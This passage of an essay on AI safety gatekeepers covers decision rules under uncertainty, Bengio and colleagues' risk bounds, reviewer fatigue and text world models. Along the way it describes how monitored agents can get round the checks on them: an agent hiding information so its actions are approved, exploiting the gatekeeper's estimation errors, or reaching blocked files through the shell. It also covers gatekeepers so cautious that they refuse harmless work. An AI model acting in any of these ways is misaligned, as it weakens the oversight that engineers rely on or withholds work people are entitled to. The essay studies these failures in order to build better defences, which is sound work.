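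Other rules for sets of probabilities are less useful here. Troffaes (2018) compares six criteria in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. One, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it would allow both verdicts on the cleanup command. Another, Γ-maximax, uses only the best case, here 0.001, and would approve the command.

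Savage's minimax regret rule, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, is a more serious rival to the worst-case rule. Regret is the gap between the chosen option and the best option under the same hypothesis. If B's risk were 0.07, approving would be worth −0.4 under B, so its regret would be 0.4. Refusing would have a regret of 0.98 under A, so minimax regret would lead to approval, while the worst-case rule would lead to refusal. At B's actual risk of 0.30, the regret from approving is 5 and both rules lead to refusal. Minimax regret directly includes the benefit lost by refusing, which the worst-case rule accounts for only through the limit.

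### Where the set should end

The verdict on the cleanup command depends on whether B is in the set, and facts about the server don't determine how plausible a hypothesis must be to be included. The gatekeeper approves the command if the minimum posterior is 0.10 and refuses it if the minimum is 0.05.

Hill describes a deeper form of this problem. Suppose two people have the same utilities and both follow the worst-case rule. One is at least as averse to uncertainty as the other exactly when her set contains the other's. The size of a set can therefore reflect either what someone believes or how cautious she wants to be. If an engineer removes B from the set, an auditor can't tell whether she has evidence against a link to the backup or just wants more approvals. Hill notes that in public decisions, such as those about climate, experts often supply the facts and society supplies the values.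 A set that mixes the two undermines that division.

A generous set has the opposite problem, because very unlikely hypotheses can determine its worst case. Suppose hypothesis D, with a posterior of one in a billion, is that an undiscovered bug makes any deletion wipe the whole disk. If D is in the set, every deletion has a worst-case risk of 1 and the gatekeeper refuses them all. Hill discusses a version of this problem with urns, in which someone who allows every possible composition of an unknown urn would rather bet on drawing black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn.

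One reply is that the set should represent a person's beliefs, which may go beyond what the evidence establishes. Someone who believes that the chance of black is between 0.4 and 0.6 would not make that extreme choice. This answers the charge of extreme caution, but she still has to judge where the set's boundary lies.

Hill's approach replaces the single set with a series of nested sets, and the stakes determine which set to use. A gatekeeper might consult only A for a deletion that engineers can reverse in a minute, A and B for one that would take a week to repair, and all three for one that nobody can reverse. The series represents belief and the function from stakes to sets represents caution, so an auditor can inspect the two separately.

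The variational rule, developed by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, keeps every hypothesis but adds a penalty to the expected utility under each one before taking the minimum, with larger penalties for less plausible hypotheses. With penalties of 0 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 30 for D, the values of approving the cleanup become 0.98, −3, −14 and 11. The minimum is −14, under C, so the gatekeeper refuses. For a routine deletion where only A and D are possible, the minimum is 0.98 and the gatekeeper approves. D no longer blocks every action, although a large enough loss would outweigh any fixed penalty.

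The smooth ambiguity rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji uses the posteriors themselves. It transforms the expected utility u under each hypothesis with a curved function that gives extra weight to bad values, and then averages the results. With the function −exp(−u/10), approving the cleanup scores

−(0.90 × 0.907 + 0.08 × 1.649 + 0.02 × 6.050) ≈ −1.07,

while refusing scores −1. The gatekeeper refuses, although the plain average of the utilities is slightly positive, at 0.12. This rule needs no boundary, and it separates beliefs (the posteriors) from caution (the curve). However, it relies on the posteriors being right, and Wald's argument was meant for cases where nobody can justify them. Hill also objects that the curve is a matter of taste, yet the rule uses it to account for weak evidence, which is a matter of belief.

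### When free information makes things worse

Worst-case verdicts can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose 4% of the folders on a server hold live data. Half of all folders have a flag, and nobody knows what it means. Under one hypothesis, all the live data is in flagged folders, so a flagged folder has an 8% chance of holding live data and an unflagged folder has none. Under the other, all the live data is in unflagged folders, so the chances are reversed.

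Before looking for a flag, the gatekeeper finds a risk of 4% under both hypotheses and approves a deletion. After looking, it finds a worst-case risk of 8% whether or not the flag is there, so it refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls it dilation when learning something widens the range of probabilities in this way. A proposer that wanted its deletions approved would have a reason to hide the flag.

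Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single prior, but here it does. At a risk of 4%, approving is worth 0.96 − 19 × 0.04 = 0.20 per folder under both hypotheses, and refusing is worth nothing, so not looking is better under both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that most economists would consider such aversion to information absurd or irrational, and they count it against accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational.

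Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the behaviour reflects a trade-off between information and commitment. If the gatekeeper could commit in advance to approving the deletion, looking at the flag would do no harm. Without that commitment, it can carry out the plan that seemed best at the start only by not looking at the flag.

Siniscalchi argues that a theory can fully keep any two of three properties, but not all three. Generality means allowing every attitude to ambiguity. Consequentialism means judging each decision only by what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that seemed best at the start. A gatekeeper that commits to its original plan gives up consequentialism, since it approves a deletion whose current worst-case risk is 8%. That approval would be hard to defend to an auditor if the deletion destroyed live data.

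We can instead give up some generality by restricting which sets of hypotheses are allowed. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that worst-case choices are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular" and each of its members is updated separately by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every hypothesis formed by combining one member's predictions for the next observation with any member's predictions for what follows each possible observation, where different observations may use different members. For any set, there is a smallest rectangular set that contains it.

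In the example, the enlargement adds a hypothesis that both kinds of folder have an 8% risk. The gatekeeper then refuses both before and after looking, so the proposer gains nothing by hiding the flag. But the added hypothesis contradicts the known overall rate of 4%, so the gatekeeper becomes consistent by ignoring that rate and refusing more. Checking the contents of a few flagged folders would be better, since it could show which of the original hypotheses is true.

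### A committee with one correct member

Under the rules so far, the true risk can exceed the number they compare with the limit. Bengio and colleagues look for conditions under which it can't. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, where one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the average can be lower than the correct prediction. If it uses the highest prediction instead, the true risk can't be higher, because the correct member's prediction is among those it considered.

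Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues take the posteriors into account. They begin with the simplest case, in which the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution (i.i.d. for short). The gatekeeper consults the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability:

| Hypothesis | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009 |
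| B | 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 |

B has the highest product, so the gatekeeper uses B's risk of 0.30 and refuses. Their Proposition 3.3 states that after some finite number of observations, the risk under the consulted hypothesis is always at least the true risk.

The proof uses the fact that, after enough i.i.d. data, the true hypothesis has and keeps the highest posterior. The consulted hypothesis has a product of posterior and risk at least as high as the true one's. Since its posterior is no higher than the true hypothesis's, its risk must be at least as high.

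Nobody knows when that point comes. Suppose two hypotheses put the frequency of some logged event at 1% and 2%, and 1% is correct. Each observation adds about 0.003 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct hypothesis. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 against it, it would take about 2,200 observations to make the odds even. If C were true in the cleanup example, that point would not have come yet, and B's 0.30 would be far below the true 0.95.

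After that point, the most probable hypothesis is the true one, so a gatekeeper that consulted only that hypothesis would get the exact risk. The practical case for the cautious choice therefore concerns the period before that point, which the proposition does not cover. The cautious choice can also stay too cautious for a long time. If the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.999 and a risk of 0.0001, a rival with a posterior of 0.001 and a risk of 0.9 still has the higher product of posterior and risk, so the gatekeeper refuses.

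The proof also requires each hypothesis to predict different observations from the others. If A and B make the same predictions about everything in the logs and differ only about a backup that no logged command has touched, more logs like these will never show which is correct.

### A bound for data that the agent influences

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely i.i.d. In that setting, the true hypothesis may never have the highest posterior probability. However, Bengio and colleagues show that for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never drops below δ times its prior.

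The proof follows the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. W is large when the evidence has been misleading. In the earlier example of the unlabelled switch, the lamp hypothesis had a prior of 0.8, so W starts at 1.25. Suppose the lamp hypothesis is true. With probability 0.1 the humming stops anyway, the posterior falls to 0.31 and W rises to 3.25. With probability 0.9 the humming continues, the posterior rises to 0.97 and W falls to 1.03. The expected new value is

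0.1 × 3.25 + 0.9 × 1.028 = 1.25,

the same as before.

W never increases on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale. Bayes' rule multiplies W by the probability of the observation averaged over all hypotheses, divided by its probability under the truth. To get the expected value, we weight each possible observation by its probability under the truth, which cancels the division. The expected value is therefore W times a sum of averaged probabilities, and that sum is at most 1.

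Ville's inequality, from 1939, completes the proof. If a process is never negative and never increases on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling after such a rise.

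With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 on the truth, the posterior of the truth has at least a 95% chance of staying at or above 0.005 forever. This bound cannot be improved much in general. Suppose the first observation has a 5% chance under the truth and is certain under its only rival, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the truth falls from 0.1 to about 0.0055, and no later evidence can raise it.

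The simplest bound on the probability of harm multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its risk of harm, then divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. For the cleanup command, this gives 0.024 / 0.005 = 4.8, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Even if A were the only hypothesis with a risk of harm, the bound would be 0.18, more than three times the limit.

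Proposition 4.5 gives a stronger bound by taking the worst case over a credible set. To build this set, the gatekeeper ranks the hypotheses by posterior and includes each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Sum so far | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 |
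| C | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With α = 0.1, the set contains only A and the gatekeeper approves at 0.001. With α = 0.05, it contains A and B, and the gatekeeper refuses at 0.30. With α = 0.01, it contains all three, and the gatekeeper refuses at 0.95.

The guarantee holds if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. The posterior of the true hypothesis then stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true hypothesis is always in the set, because the sum of posteriors never exceeds 1, and so the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk. If δ = 0.05 and the prior is 0.1, α must be below 0.005, which admits all three hypotheses in the example.

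This gives a principled boundary for the set, based on the acceptable chance of failure and the prior probability of the true hypothesis. But nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so someone has to choose a lower limit for its prior. With a million equally likely hypotheses, α must be below 0.00000005. A designer who adds hypotheses to avoid misspecification therefore has to accept a more cautious gatekeeper.

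The set is always finite because each member must have at least a share α of the set's total posterior. It can therefore have at most 1/α members, which is 200 when α = 0.005. With the same α, the maximum is 21 if the most likely hypothesis has a posterior of 0.9, and 199 if that posterior is 0.01. The gatekeeper may therefore have to consult more hypotheses when the evidence is less decisive.

The bound covers all actions at all times together, so δ is the chance that it ever fails. The limit C applies to each action separately. Every approved action may carry a risk of up to C, so an agent can accumulate a high total risk even if the bound never fails.

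### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. For each arm, the agent can see which of ten features are present. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward.

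If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes. The threshold roughly equals the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues wanted to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the gatekeeper refuses all ten arms.

The experiment compared four kinds of gatekeeper over 10,000 episodes, with several values of the limit C. The first used the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and risk, the second used the worst case over the credible set, and the third used the posterior average. The fourth used the true risk, which a real gatekeeper would not know.

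- The cheating gatekeeper had almost no explosions at low limits but many at C = 0.1, because a risk just under 0.1 at each step adds up.
- The posterior average had no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits. It generally earned less than the cheating gatekeeper.
- The credible set with α close to 0 refused almost every arm, so it had few explosions and little reward, even at higher limits. With α close to 1, it rarely refused and explosions were frequent.
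- For middling values of α, the credible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.
- The highest-product rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α, although the data were not i.i.d. as its proof requires.

The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for the credible set over simple averaging. The test favoured averaging, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution the agent used as its prior. A conservative rule should help most when the prior is wrong, and the experiment didn't test that case.

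Intermediate values of α also had no useful guarantee. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theory gives no guarantee at all for α above 1/1,024. The gatekeeper refused nearly everything when α was low enough for a guarantee.

In a separate test without refusals or explosions, larger values of α produced credible sets whose highest risk was at or above the true risk much more often than the theoretical guarantee. This high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

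### What the guarantee depends on

The true hypothesis must have a positive prior. In the cleanup example, the hypotheses don't include the nightly job that copies deletions to the backup, so no value of α will admit it. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior can fail to settle when the true hypothesis is missing. If a coin is fair but the model allows only a 60% or a 40% chance of heads, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

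The gatekeeper must also compute the posteriors. A simulation can list 1,024 hypotheses, but a learned world model can express far too many to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly. A complete hypothesis about the world would be too large to handle, so they also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

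For every action, the gatekeeper must also search the credible set for its most dangerous member. An incomplete search can only make the risk estimate too low. If the set contains B but the search finds only A, the gatekeeper approves the cleanup at an estimated risk of 0.001. Errors in the estimated posteriors can make the risk estimate too high or too low, but a proposer that tries many actions will tend to find those whose risk the gatekeeper underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

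The record of harm can fail too. One hypothesis might predict when harm *occurs*, and another when the system *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so if they start with equal probabilities, their probabilities will still be equal after 10,000 accurate records.

Suppose a cleanup destroys customer data along with the error logs, so the record shows no harm. If the hypothesis about actual harm gave that record a probability of 0.01 and the other hypothesis gave it 0.99, the posterior of the actual-harm hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.01. With α = 0.05, that hypothesis drops out of the credible set, and the gatekeeper then treats unrecorded harm as no harm.

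A small enough α very probably keeps both hypotheses in the set until the first such failure. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the hypothesis about actual harm, the gatekeeper can refuse the first action that would tamper with them. It has to refuse then, because after the tampering the evidence will favour the wrong hypothesis.

The guarantee limits only false approvals. Some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data while wrongly predicting that safe actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

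## The cost of refusing and the option of asking for help

The most cautious gatekeepers in the exploding bandit refused almost every arm. Refusing that often on a server mostly wastes work, but in other settings a refusal can itself cause harm.

### When refusing does harm

If a self-driving car's gatekeeper refuses every manoeuvre with an uncertain outcome, the car may stop in a motorway lane, where a lorry could hit it. Withholding a medical treatment can also be dangerous. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 8% of patients, and the untreated infection does comparable damage in 20%. A gatekeeper with a 5% limit on the risk of serious harm would refuse the drug, leaving the patient with a 20% risk instead of 8%. In such cases the gatekeeper also has to predict what will happen if it refuses, and that prediction may be just as uncertain.

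Refusals can also lead people to switch the gatekeeper off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some tools ran commands in a sandbox that blocked legitimate test suites and builds, then offered to rerun the failed commands outside it. Repeated offers pushed users to disable the sandbox. Users who faced frequent approval prompts often approved everything blindly or chose a mode in which the agent runs unchecked.

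Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A strict gatekeeper stops 9 of them, and a milder one, which users leave on, stops 7. If users switch off the strict one with probability s, an average of 1 + 9s dangerous commands get through, compared with 3 for the milder one. The strict gatekeeper is therefore less safe if s is above about 22%.

### Alternatives to a plain refusal

A gatekeeper that doesn't approve an action has four possible responses:

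| Response | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The action does not run | A situation that stays safe without the action |
| Fallback | A safer action replaces it | A known safe alternative |
| Delay | The gatekeeper gathers evidence, then decides | Time, and an observation that could change the verdict |
| Referral | A person decides | Someone who can answer in time and knows something the gatekeeper does not |

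All four options are available for the cleanup command. The gatekeeper can refuse it as long as the disk has space, or move the files to another folder instead of deleting them. It can delay while it checks the folder for links and prints the path variable, or ask the engineer who set up the backups. A car at motorway speed has no time to ask for help and little time to delay, so it needs a fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. A fallback can still leave the task undone, as UNISafe's did in some of its runs.

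An agent may also find a way around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies permission. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not apply to its shell commands, so an agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool could print it from the shell. A refusal therefore has to block the effect of an action, whichever command would produce it.

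In software, engineers can also make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

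Staging reduces the loss L from a false approval, which raises the acceptable risk R/(R + L). It doesn't help with actions such as leaking a password, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports, so a gatekeeper still has to block some actions in advance.

### Caution without discrimination

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that conservative rules add little and that nearly all the value comes from good predictions. Suppose a gatekeeper has to block code that contains a hidden security hole. If its world model can't distinguish such code from sound code, a hole remains plausible in every program, and a worst-case rule refuses them all. To tell the two apart, they argue, the model would need nearly as much skill as the agent that wrote the code.

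Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 code changes, 10 of which are certain to cause harm. If losing a good change counts as a loss of 1 and a harm counts as a loss of 19, approving everything gives a total loss of 190, and refusing everything gives 990. A gatekeeper that refuses at random has an expected loss between these two figures, so it can never beat approving everything.

A gatekeeper that blocks 8 of the 10 dangerous changes and 50 of the harmless ones has a total loss of only 2 × 19 + 50 = 88. Blocking flagged changes reduces the loss only if the gatekeeper flags dangerous changes at more than 990/190, or about 5.2, times the rate at which it flags harmless ones. If a harm were 1,000 times as bad as a lost change, refusing everything would be better than approving everything. Approving some changes would then help only if the gatekeeper cleared harmless changes at more than about ten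 times the rate at which it cleared dangerous ones.

The critics are therefore right that refusing under uncertainty is useful only to the extent that the model can tell riskier changes from safer ones. But the model doesn't have to recognise the security hole itself. Suppose 900 of the changes are routine and include 1 dangerous one, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and include 9. A gatekeeper that can recognise only unfamiliarity refuses those 100. It approves 1 dangerous change, a loss of 19, and refuses 91 safe ones, a loss of 91. The total of 110 is well below the 190 lost by approving everything, although the gatekeeper cannot tell which of the 100 are dangerous. The method fails if the holes are mostly in code that looks routine.

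Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that the world model needs to predict only the variables in the safety specification, which can be much easier than doing the agent's job. For example, learning the rules of chess is easier than learning to play well, and the rules are enough to check whether a chess program can be beaten within a given number of moves. The critics answer that a safety variable may depend on almost anything, so predicting it could be as hard as predicting the world.

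Which side is right depends on the specification. Whether a cleanup touches a backup depends largely on links and settings that the gatekeeper can look up, while whether code contains an exploitable hole depends on what attackers may discover. The reports about coding agents support the defenders on questions like the first, which are easier. In 52 of the reports, a filter failed because it judged a command's text instead of its effect. For example, an ordinary build command can run a malicious script from a dependency without any sign of it in the command's text. A file system that records what the command reads and changes can reveal such effects without a more intelligent model.

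*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) provides evidence for the critics. Its gatekeeper, a language model helped by fixed rules for clear cases, scored the risk of 125 agent actions chosen mainly for their difficulty. To catch every dangerous action, it had to stop nearly all the safe ones too. One person labeled the actions and judged two thirds of them dangerous, so the rates would be different in ordinary work.

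### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A mentor can help an agent that is too cautious to find out for itself which unfamiliar actions are safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It prefers the plan whose lowest predicted reward across these models is highest.

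For the cleanup command, an agent with β = 0.85 considers only hypothesis A, because A's posterior is 0.90. With β = 0.95 it also considers B, and with β = 0.99 it considers all three hypotheses. Suppose β is 0.95, and deleting the folder is worth 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B, while leaving it alone is worth 0.6 under both. The agent prefers to leave the folder alone, because the worst case is then 0.6 instead of 0.4.

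Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose instead. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under them. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if it samples hypothesis A and a mentor who would delete the folder, the mentor's value is 0.9. The agent's own worst-case value is 0.6, so it defers if the margin is below 0.3. It also defers if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

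Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any unprecedented event in a broad class, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

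The proof adds a hypothesis that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. With a high enough β, the agent very probably keeps the disaster hypothesis in its set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

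(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior of the disaster hypothesis. If w is one in 100,000 and the acceptable chance of failure is 5%, β must be 0.9999995.

Such a high β makes the agent avoid harmless novelties too. Cohen and Hutter sum up their results as "pessimists respect precedent". Before anyone has used a new compression tool on the server, the hypothesis that it ruins everything fits the data as well as the truth does. The agent may therefore leave the tool alone until the mentor uses it and the reward that follows refutes the hypothesis. Raising β adds models to the set, which can only lower the agent's worst-case value and make it defer more readily. More safety therefore means less autonomy, at least until the agent has learned more.

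The results assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true one, that its list of mentor models includes the real mentor, and that true rewards never fall to zero. The protection doesn't cover an event that the mentor's own choice brings about. The long-run results put no limit on how long the agent will take to match the mentor or stop needing help. The calculation is generally intractable, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a model for practical approximations.

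### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain rates for this kind of learning without using Bayes' rule. At each of T steps, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it at every step. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

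Most learning algorithms try every option and recover from their mistakes. The 2025 sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, gives a two-action example where this fails. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Without help, it can only guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

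A mentor isn't enough if the agent can't apply the mentor's answers to new situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. This means that using the mentor's action from one situation in another at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, reusing the mentor's action adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

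They then prove that this assumption is still not enough in general. Suppose the situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, each guess adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 80,000. After 900,000 guesses, however, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

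The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not permanent. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest situation in which the mentor answered with that action, and asks for help if that situation is too far from the current one. The agent makes fewer mistakes because it learns from the answers, and the distance check limits the damage from each mistake. As T grows, the agent's total regret and its rate of questions both approach zero.

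The 2025 sequel extends this to settings where actions determine which situations the agent meets later. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each runs separately from the same start. Comparing them only in the situations the agent reached would count an agent as successful after it had ruined everything, because no action could then do better.

Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor also earns nearly as much reward per step. The intuition is that a permanent mistake loses at most the reward from all the remaining steps. Over 10,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an extra 1% chance of such a mistake reduces the total reward by at most 100 on average, or 0.01 per step. As the extra chance approaches zero, so does this loss per step.

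The rate of questions can fall very slowly. Leaving out constants, the sequel's bound on this rate is T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, the bound is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Reducing it to 1% with ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing data could greatly improve the bounds.

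They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. On a server, two commands can look identical while an unset variable makes one far more destructive, so a useful measure would have to place them far apart. The agent must also observe its situation completely, and a mentor has to be available whenever it asks for help.

### What a reviewer can catch

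In these theorems, the mentor chooses the action. With most real gatekeepers, a person instead decides whether to approve an action the agent has chosen, which is harder. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. For example, an engineer who would never delete a live backup might still approve a command that does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that offers both simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can change the action or add context. Return of control is closer to what the theorems assume.

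The person may also lack the facts the gatekeeper lacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. If the gatekeeper refers the cleanup to a reviewer because it is unsure about a link, and the prompt doesn't mention the link, the reviewer may approve the command for the same reason the agent proposed it.

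Reviewers also get tired. Turan simulated one who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gatekeeper referred all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With a gatekeeper that referred 88% of harmless actions, the attacker needed 50 harmless actions to have a 40% chance of success.

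Turan based these figures on an assumed fatigue curve and did not measure any human reviewers. The simulation shows that referring fewer actions *can* be safer, but the best referral rate depends on how quickly real people tire and recover. Even at the best rate, a large share of the dangerous actions got through, so the gatekeeper also needs to be better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

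Evidence from real use is less precise. The Singapore Consensus reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting works for mistakes that develop slowly, but it would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

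*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A gatekeeper that treats every past approval as evidence of safety would therefore learn partly from people who were not paying attention. The study suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help reviewers save their attention for irreversible actions.

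### When a question is worth asking

The gatekeeper can decide whether to investigate or ask by using the same calculation as for reading action Y's script. It calculates the value of information, which is the expected loss of the best decision now minus the expected loss of the best decision after the answer. The gatekeeper should ask if this difference is greater than the loss from asking, including the delay and the use of the reviewer's attention.

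With harm 19 times as bad as losing a good action, the best decision on the cleanup command without further evidence is to approve it, at the expected loss of 0.83 lost good actions found earlier. Several checks could reduce this loss:

| Check | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a link to the backup | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Print the path variable | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Do both | 0.07 | 0.76 |
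| Ask a fresh reviewer | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Ask a tired reviewer | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The fresh reviewer is assumed to reject the command 80% of the time if B or C is true, and the tired one 20% of the time. Both wrongly reject it 5% of the time if A is true. If a review is as undesirable as losing 0.2 good actions, the fresh reviewer is worth asking and the tired one is not. The two automatic checks together are worth more than either reviewer and probably take almost no resources to run, so the gatekeeper should run them first.

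The actions with the highest predicted risk are not always the best ones to refer to a reviewer. If an action has a well-established 95% risk, refusing it has an expected loss of only 0.05, so the reviewer's answer can reduce the expected loss by at most that amount. Turan proposes, as future work, referring actions according to the expected benefit of a review and the reviewer's remaining attention. Such a policy would reserve people's time for cases where their answer could change the verdict.

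However, this calculation covers only the gatekeeper's own hypotheses, so a gatekeeper that considers only hypothesis A gives every question a value of zero and never asks. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also asks at random in familiar situations, so it doesn't depend entirely on its own detection of unfamiliar ones. Engineers could likewise review a random 1% of approved commands. If the nightly job that copies deletions to the backup affected 50 of the approved commands, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to check the backup the next morning to notice the loss.

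## Gatekeepers built on language models

Software agents work largely with text, such as file listings, terminal output and web pages, so a language model can serve as a gatekeeper's world model. It takes a description of the situation and the proposed action, and predicts the result in text. For the cleanup command, the prediction might be "Deletes 4,000 temporary files and frees 12 GB." The gatekeeper lets the command run only if the predicted result is acceptable.

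*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these text world models and defines one as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a textual description of the next state. A single description does not include a probability, so the gatekeeper needs some other way to find out how reliable the language model's predictions about this server are.

### Building and using a text world model

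Engineers can prompt an existing language model for the prediction, fine-tune one on records of what earlier actions did, or have one write a program that simulates the environment. According to the survey, prompting takes the least work, but the predictions are poorly calibrated and sometimes made up. Fine-tuned models are more accurate but hard to verify. A program gives repeatable, checkable results, but only where somebody can state the rules exactly. A gatekeeper could combine these methods. For example, ordinary code can look up the path variable and follow the folder's links, leaving less for the language model to predict.

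A text world model can describe the whole next state or only what changes. Describing only the changes suits web pages, where an action usually alters a handful of elements on a very long page. But if that description doesn't mention a backup, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the model predicted that the backup would survive or made no prediction about it. Engineers can avoid this by writing a prompt that requires a prediction for each item the safety specification protects.

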